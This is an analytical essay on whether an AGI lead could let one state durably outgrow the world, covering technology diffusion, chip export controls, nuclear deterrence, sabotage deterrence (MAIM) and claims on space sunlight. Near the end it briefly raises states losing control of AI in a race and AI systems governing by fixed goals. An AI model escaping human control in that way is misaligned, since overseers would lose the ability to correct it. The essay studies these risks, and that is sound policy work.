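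Abramovitz argues that catching up takes *social capability* as well as a technological gap. A country catches up fastest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced", with educated workers, managers who can run large firms and banks that can finance them. He admits that nobody knows exactly what social capability is or how to measure it. The pace also depends on how much firms invest, how easily workers can move from farming to industry, and on trade and foreign investment, which carry knowledge between countries. Western Europe and Japan had most of these advantages after 1945.

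*Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012), by the economist Nancy Stokey, models how technology spreads to less advanced countries. In the model, technology flows in freely from abroad, but each country has to build its own skills. Depending on its policies and starting point, a country either keeps pace with the most advanced economies or stagnates at a low level of technology, however far the others advance. Today's great powers already have engineers, factories and banks, so they are much more likely to keep pace than to stagnate.

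### How long new techniques take to arrive

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long 25 technologies took to reach up to 139 countries. A country's *adoption lag* for a technology is how many years the best version in use there is behind the best in the world. In the table, fast adopters are countries at the 10th percentile of lags and slow adopters are those at the 90th.

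| Technology | Invented | Lag of fast adopters, years | Average lag, years | Lag of slow adopters, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 58 | 130 | 171 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 26 | 73 | 120 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 16 | 47 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 6 | 36 | 65 |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 | 23 | 29 | 33 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

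Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, and fastest outside the West. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically reached non-Western countries 42 years later than Western ones. For a technology invented in 1983, the difference is about three years.

But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it has widened. After allowing for differences in income, the trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, but one invented in 1983 only about a quarter as intensively. The trend explains only a tenth of the variation. Still, when Comin and Mestieri put the trends in arrival and use into a growth model, they reproduce about three-quarters of the widening income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Late arrival explains much of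 the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low use explains the divergence in the twentieth. Comin (2016) concludes in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* that people exaggerate the chances of poor countries leapfrogging richer ones with new technology.

### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading a new technology through their whole economy, whoever invented it. He means *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users".

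Ding is arguing against the *leading-sector* view, in which a state rises by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing new industries. Modelski and Thompson's theory of world leadership is one example. Ding said on a podcast by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he began studying past industrial revolutions for lessons about competition in AI, and that the evidence from all his cases pointed away from this standard account.

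Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers three cases. He argues that Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to work across different trades. In the second, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts through far more industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the third case, American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors, as Wellisz recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024). It did not, and Ding credits the wider use of computers across the American economy.

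Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and two of them have other explanations. Faster population growth accounted for more than half of America's growth lead over Britain between 1870 and 1913, so the spread of machine tools can explain only part of it. Japan's growth would have slowed anyway as the country ran out of foreign techniques to copy. Ding's argument is more convincing about output per person than about total output.

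If he is right, inventing AGI first would be worth less than it seems. Electric motors took about forty years to spread through American factories. If AGI spread as slowly, a rival that invented it later but adopted it faster could still come out ahead. But AGI might spread faster than electricity did if it could redesign factories and train workers itself.

### How far behind are the followers in AI?

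Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. The time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one measures how long a company can keep a capability to itself. Epoch AI put this lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using a different method, at about three months in late 2025. In early 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

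These estimates compare released models, so they understate the lead of a company that holds back its best model. They also understate how far behind a developer is if it tunes its models to well-known tests.

A seven-month lead in AI would be small at today's growth rates. But if output followed AI with the same delay in both countries and came to double every month, the leader's output would be 128 times the follower's.

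Followers catch up partly by learning from what leaders publish. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and published a graph showing that its answers improved when it used more computing time. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Davidson thinks the announcement and graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

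Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called *distillation*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor, but it illustrates why any leader would find it hard to sell its technology and keep it secret, since the answers it sells can be used to train rival models.

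AI use varies more between countries than access does. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones, and that the gap had widened since the first half of the year. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 64 per cent, and the United States 24th, at 28 per cent. An IMF paper cited by Coefficient Giving, which uses data on activity on Windows devices, also finds that poor countries lag. Such data may miss some use in countries where most people go online by phone. None of these figures measures how much people produce with AI, which matters most for growth.

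### What chip export controls have slowed

Chips are harder to copy than ideas, because a country that knows how an advanced chip works still needs the equipment to make it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

The chip rules have changed often:

- **2022–23:** Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections that kept it within the limits. The American government banned it in October 2023.
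- **2025:** Nvidia then sold the weaker H20. The government stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying.
- **December 2025:** President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.
- **January 2026:** A new rule let officials approve H200 exports case by case and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. In late February, Nvidia said that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

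The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to export to China when Nvidia introduced them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

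The controls seem to have limited China's computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of them, told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Nobody can know how close Chinese models would be without the controls, and chips stockpiled earlier may have delayed the controls' effect.

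A shortage of chips probably limits how much a country can use AI more than it delays when the country gets it. A Chinese company might match an American model within months but have the computing power to run far fewer copies of it. If AI systems came to do most research and office work, running fewer copies would be like having a smaller workforce. China's government has chosen to accept some of the shortage by discouraging purchases of American chips so that its own chip industry can grow.

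### Could a leader keep its secrets after AGI?

Davidson expects technology to spread widely after AGI unless a government tries hard to stop it. Because most factories and workers are outside the United States, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers. Buyers could take the resulting products apart and learn from them.

Each sale to a foreign firm would make both firms richer, but it would also teach the buyer's country something about the technology, which the seller has little reason to care about. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to ban many profitable deals or make foreign buyers pay for what their countries learned. Davidson doubts that it would do this for its own advantage, since the policy would make Americans poorer at first and shut out friendly democracies. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely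 to extend today's export controls to keep AGI from authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power and ran the country with obedient AI could also ban such deals.

Kokotajlo thinks a leader could keep its advantage much more easily. When AI systems do the research, fewer people know the secrets, so there are fewer people to bribe or recruit as spies. The leader could keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second best, which might still be far ahead of anything else on the market. Foreign engineers might not understand the new products they took apart, or might finish copying them only after they were obsolete.

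He also argues that copying would be too slow. Suppose the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, and foreign engineers need a year to copy a new machine. By the time they finish, the leader has made a century's worth of ordinary progress. If the followers have AI that makes copying 10 times faster, the gap shrinks to about 10 years of ordinary progress, and if it makes copying 100 times faster, to one year.

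Davidson replies that copying should speed up as much as invention does, because the copier starts with more clues. That is true if both sides have equally good AI, but Kokotajlo imagines a leader with superhuman AI whose rivals have nothing close to it. So they disagree mostly about how much worse the followers' AI would be, and for how long.

Davidson concedes that if AI research accelerated as quickly as Kokotajlo expects, a six-month lead could, by his estimate, be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. German companies using Chinese AI six months behind America's might then be unable to copy American products in time. But he expects software improvement to slow eventually, after which other countries would obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories took many more years, those countries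 would still have time to catch up.

Kokotajlo thinks the leader would build its new industry too quickly for the spread of technology to let others keep up. He also expects the leader to use its temporary advantage to slow its rivals through sabotage or political manoeuvring.

Technology would also be more likely to spread if several American companies sold equally good AI, because at least one would probably let foreign customers use it to copy American products. If only one company had such AI and also made those products, it would have good reason to forbid the copying. Today's AI market looks more like the first case, since several developers are close together and open-weight models are not far behind. But a government that merged its AI companies into one national project would create the second.

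### Could poor countries fall behind without any secrecy?

Countries can diverge even if every technique is freely available, as Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and colleagues show in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020). In their model, robots can do people's work, and two countries differ only in overall efficiency. The more efficient country pays higher wages, so its firms gain more from replacing workers and use more robots. That country therefore benefits more when robots improve, and investors move money there from the poorer country, whose GDP falls for a time. If robots replace only unskilled workers, the poorer country's exports may lose value and its GDP may fall permanently.

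Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the mathematics behind Coefficient Giving's analysis, in which poor countries automate along the same path as rich ones but later. Firms replace a worker once a machine costs less. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000, but not in Malawi's capital, where a worker earns $2,000. The delay is:

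lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A poorer country's cost disadvantage is its ratio of machine costs to wages divided by the same ratio in the richer country. If the disadvantage is ten and machine costs halve every three years, the poorer country lags by about ten years, the figure Coefficient Giving uses. In the robot example, Malawi's disadvantage is about 32, so machine costs must halve five times, which takes 15 years.

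This formula weakens the case for a runaway divergence. If AI made machine costs halve every year instead of every three, Malawi's lag would fall from 15 years to five. A lag that shortens as progress speeds up would widen the gap in output much less than the fixed lag that Coefficient Giving assumes. But poor countries may lack reliable electricity, skilled managers and affordable loans, and cheaper machines would not solve all of those problems.

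Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the analysis, thinks that even a ten-year lag is too optimistic, because many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Countries that did catch up often began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and robots could close off that route. Coefficient Giving accepts that some countries might never reach the same level of automation. It says AI could supply missing expertise, for example by helping a Nigerian firm run a chemical plant that is short of chemical engineers, but doubts that this would outweigh the other obstacles.

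China has installed more industrial robots than any other country despite its low wages, and Coefficient Giving counts it among the leading economies. A model of why Malawi would fall behind is therefore little help in predicting whether China would.

Even if poor countries fell far behind rich ones, that alone would not bring one great power much closer to outgrowing the world. Coefficient Giving's group of poorer countries has 5.4 billion people with an average income of about $4,200, and produces roughly a fifth of world output. If their output fell to a fifth of its present size relative to everyone else's, and all the other economies grew at the same rate, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to only about 30 per cent. To reach half, the United States would also have to grow much faster than China, Europe and Japan, which are much better able to copy what it does.

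## Could an economic lead become lasting dominance without war?

North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and far less than a thousandth of world output, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state that outgrew the rest of the world would face the same obstacle with every nuclear power. It would be dominant only if it could get round nuclear deterrence, and would stay dominant only if its rivals neither stopped it nor caught up.

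### What wealth can buy against a nuclear power

James Fearon, who explained preventive war as a commitment problem, defends nuclear deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength mattered most. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in his view, because each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer state can win if it cares more about the dispute. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, and America's vast superiority has not made him give up his nuclear weapons.

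Deterrence protects a state's survival much better than its lesser interests. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1956, yet it withdrew from Suez largely because the United States refused to support the pound. Fearon accepts that better AI might help a state seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a state that outgrew the rest of the world might dictate terms to most countries while a few nuclear powers kept their independence.

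Those few states could probably afford to keep their arsenals. If world output rose 100-fold and a nuclear state's share fell to 1 per cent, it would still produce as much as the whole world does today. The threat to its deterrent would come from what the leader could build with the other 99 per cent.

### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list several ways AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent. It might make the ocean "transparent", revealing where missile submarines are hiding, locate mobile launchers on land, or design a missile defence that left an enemy unable to strike back. They suggest that a state with sole possession of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But they do not show how any of these methods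 would work.

Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain too uncertain to attempt. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same time, and AI could not guarantee that every sensor and missile worked. Suppose there are 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, the chance is still only 82 per cent. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so the attacker would not know whether its real chance of success was closer to 13 or 82 per cent.

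The chances might not be independent, however, because a method that found one submarine might find all of them. This is why a transparent ocean would be so serious. Fearon argues that the weaker state would adapt. It could deploy decoys or, as a colleague suggested to him, keep its missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. If the leader built good missile defences, the weaker state could use undersea drones or smuggle bombs into the leader's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

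Fearon also argues that a vastly larger economy gives a state no meaningful ability to conquer a nuclear power, but that may be too strong if the gap becomes extreme. Suppose stopping one extra warhead costs 20 times as much as adding one. If the two economies were the same size, the defender would soon run out of money. But a leader with more than about 95 per cent of the two states' combined output could pay to counter every added warhead while spending no larger a share of its output than its rival. It would still need an almost perfect defence, since a single warhead can destroy a city, and the rival could look for a route that the defence did not cover. Deterrence therefore looks secure against a leader with 60 per cent of world output and less certain against one with 99 per cent.

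Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that anyone can settle in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They suggest that people guessing about this may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. They also warn that fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. A weaker state losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

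### Would rivals wait?

A state that expects its deterrent to fail has a reason to attack while the deterrent still works. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI in three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

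The second finding fits the usual pattern of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks first. A leader whose technology is about to spread is in decline relative to its rivals. Its military advantage is greatest before they copy the technology, and if AI has improved its weapons, it may expect to win with few losses. A follower would have to attack a stronger opponent on uncertain evidence. So a leader that expected others to catch up might be more dangerous than one that expected to keep pulling away.

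A follower might also see more to gain from watching the leader than from attacking it. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first and then try to use it better. Spying on their laboratories would then help China catch up, while attacking them would destroy the source of the techniques it hoped to copy.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubting that a rival would start a war. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the target's AI programme, and neither China nor the United States is likely to attack a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. The first reason may be weakening, since President Trump has claimed, in a line they quote, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They don't rule out war, because the United States risked nuclear war over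 Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

They worry most that a race would lead states to neglect safety and lose control of the AI. In that case, the state with the largest economy might not control that economy.

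### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

States could also try to stop a leader without going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that might give one state control over the others. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

- **Espionage:** agents or hackers find out what the rival is building.
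- **Covert sabotage:** they tamper with training data or make chips fail more often.
- **Open cyberattack:** they disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
- **Physical attack:** missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres or power stations.
- **Wider hostilities:** the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They want governments to agree on what each step means, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that states do not attack ordinary AI services by mistake. They hope the resulting stalemate would delay superintelligence while governments worked out how to verify what others were building.

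Sabotage could greatly reduce a lead if growth had become very fast. If output doubled every two months, a six-month delay would make the leader miss three doublings, leaving it with an eighth of the output it would otherwise have had.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises the objections he raised with two RAND colleagues. They think the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence would seldom be good enough to justify an attack, and AI development has no obvious point at which to launch one. A state that moved fast enough might also become able to block the attack before it came. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could disarm the other, while MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.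 Constant suspicion could produce what the three critics called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The missing threshold is a particular problem if the danger comes from growth. A saboteur can target a single large training project, but an economy outgrowing the rest of the world has thousands of factories, power stations and data centres. When growth accelerates, most of the gap also opens late, so a rival would have to attack over a modest lead or wait until the leader might be too strong.

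Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure harder to disable. He expects this to work because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest. But gradual technical progress can still produce a huge economic gap if growth keeps accelerating, and his advice to keep up would not help a state that had tried to and failed.

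### Can a leader reassure the others?

A leader might avoid both sabotage and war by convincing rivals that it would leave them alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government could make the same promise while waiting for its chance, so Patell and Guest look for *costly signals*, which an honest government would be willing to send and an aggressive one would not.

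| Type of cost | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems respect other states' sovereignty |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | The same spending, repeated every year |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets left with a third country |

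Sunk and instalment costs fail because the leader pays them whether or not it keeps its promise. Suppose dominance is worth V to an aggressive leader and the signal costs m. If the leader must pay m either way, it compares V − m from breaking the promise with −m from keeping it, so m doesn't affect its choice. It will pay, avoid an attack, and then dominate its rivals. If it pays only when it breaks the promise, it compares V − m with 0, so it will keep the promise if m is at least as large as V.

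Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would do that much harm. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other states would have little power to punish a country that had outgrown them. They think deposits could work better, because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

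Rapid growth makes a deposit harder to set, an instance of what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. A deposit worth 10 per cent of GDP would be worth only 0.1 per cent after the economy had grown 100-fold, so the deposit would have to grow too. A dominant leader might also be able to take the deposit back by force, if it acted before the host could destroy it.

A stronger guarantee would make the leader unable to attack. The leader might build AI systems that refused to help with conquest, or weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would need proof that these limits worked, that no unrestricted systems existed in secret, and that the restricted systems could not help design unrestricted successors. Nobody can reliably prove any of these things today.

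Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack, though. In Patell and Guest's model, the follower attacks if it expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting. If war would mean a loss of 1 and domination a loss of 5, it attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. Suppose it puts the chance that AI makes domination possible at 80 per cent, the chance that the leader gets that far at 70 per cent, and the chance that the leader would then use its power at 50 per cent. The combined chance is 28 per cent, so it attacks. If the leader can lower the last estimate to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 17 per cent and the follower waits. A promise might also need to hold for only a few years if the follower expects to catch up.

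However, a leader could keep this promise and still outgrow everyone. A rival that fully believed it would survive might still object to ending up with 1 per cent of world output.

### How entrenchment changes the calculation

A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has more reason to care about the distant future than an elected leader with a few years left in office, so he might take a rival's slow but steady growth more seriously. He would also have more years of power to lose, so a war that risked nuclear retaliation would look even worse to him. Expecting a long rule therefore makes preventive war more tempting mainly when the ruler thinks he could survive it.

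Entrenchment would also give rivals one less reason to be patient. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued for containing the Soviet Union partly because he expected Soviet power to mellow or break up in time. Rivals could not expect that of a regime that used machines to stay in power.

It is less clear whether others would believe an entrenched leader's promises. Patell and Guest describe a *type shift problem*, in which a country's intentions change because new people take charge or the existing leaders change their minds. A permanent ruler would remove the risk of a hostile successor. If AI systems governed according to fixed, stored goals, even the ruler's death might change little. But rivals would still have to learn what those goals were, and a ruler who behaved well while others could resist him might behave differently once they could not.

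An entrenched ruler would also have fewer ways to commit himself to restraint. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force and appointing officials with a record of restraint. These measures work only if a legislature or officials can obstruct the ruler, and an entrenched ruler would not depend on either. His intentions might be more stable than a democracy's, but his promises would probably be less credible unless he left something valuable outside his control.

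Entrenchment might protect weaker states as well. A rich power can bribe foreign officials or support a revolt, but those methods would be less useful against a government whose police and soldiers were loyal machines. The rich power would have to look for weaknesses in the machines instead. If the government also had nuclear weapons, it might remain independent even with a very small share of world output.

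### Making a lead permanent

If growth reaches a technological limit, followers can catch up after the leader has stopped. Forethought points out that the leader could prevent this if, while still ahead, it took resources that nobody owns. The largest is sunlight, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A state that put huge numbers of solar collectors in space could power far more industry than the Earth can support, if it could find enough material to build the collectors.

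Suppose the leader's economy is temporarily five times the size of the follower's. If the two states then divided the sun's energy in proportion to their output, the leader would take five-sixths. Even if the follower later copied all of the leader's technology, it would still have only a sixth of the energy.

If states claimed sunlight in proportion to their economic output, the leader would keep its lead but not increase it. A state with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the sunlight. Forethought considers this a natural outcome, because other states would resist a leader that tried to take all the sunlight, which would let it dominate them. The leader might get more than its proportional share if it could convince other states that it would respect their sovereignty, or if an early start gave it a lasting advantage.

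How much an early start matters depends on how fast industry in space could grow. Suppose machines there build more machines until they use all the available sunlight, and the leader's first set is 1.5 times the size of everyone else's combined, matching a 60 to 40 split of world output.

| Leader's head start | Time for space industry to double | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 60% |
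| 1 year | 1 year | 75% |
| 1 year | 2 months | 99% |

These figures assume that neither side interferes with the other. States with 40 per cent of world output could attack the leader's launch sites or its first machines in space, and would have a strong reason to do so early. They might instead bargain for a guaranteed share, but the leader would have to convince them that it would honour the agreement once it was much stronger.

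Existing law gives them some grounds to object. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, forbids states to appropriate space or celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. It leaves unclear who owns extracted materials. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they mine from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system as a common heritage, but none of the three main space powers has joined it.

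The 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight a state may collect, and states keep control of the objects they launch. A leading state could fill the best orbits with its own collectors and deny that it had claimed any territory. Other governments could call this appropriation by occupation, which the treaty bans, but they would have no reliable way to enforce their view. The leader could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but that would give its rivals a clear warning and a reason to unite, which economic growth at home might never do.
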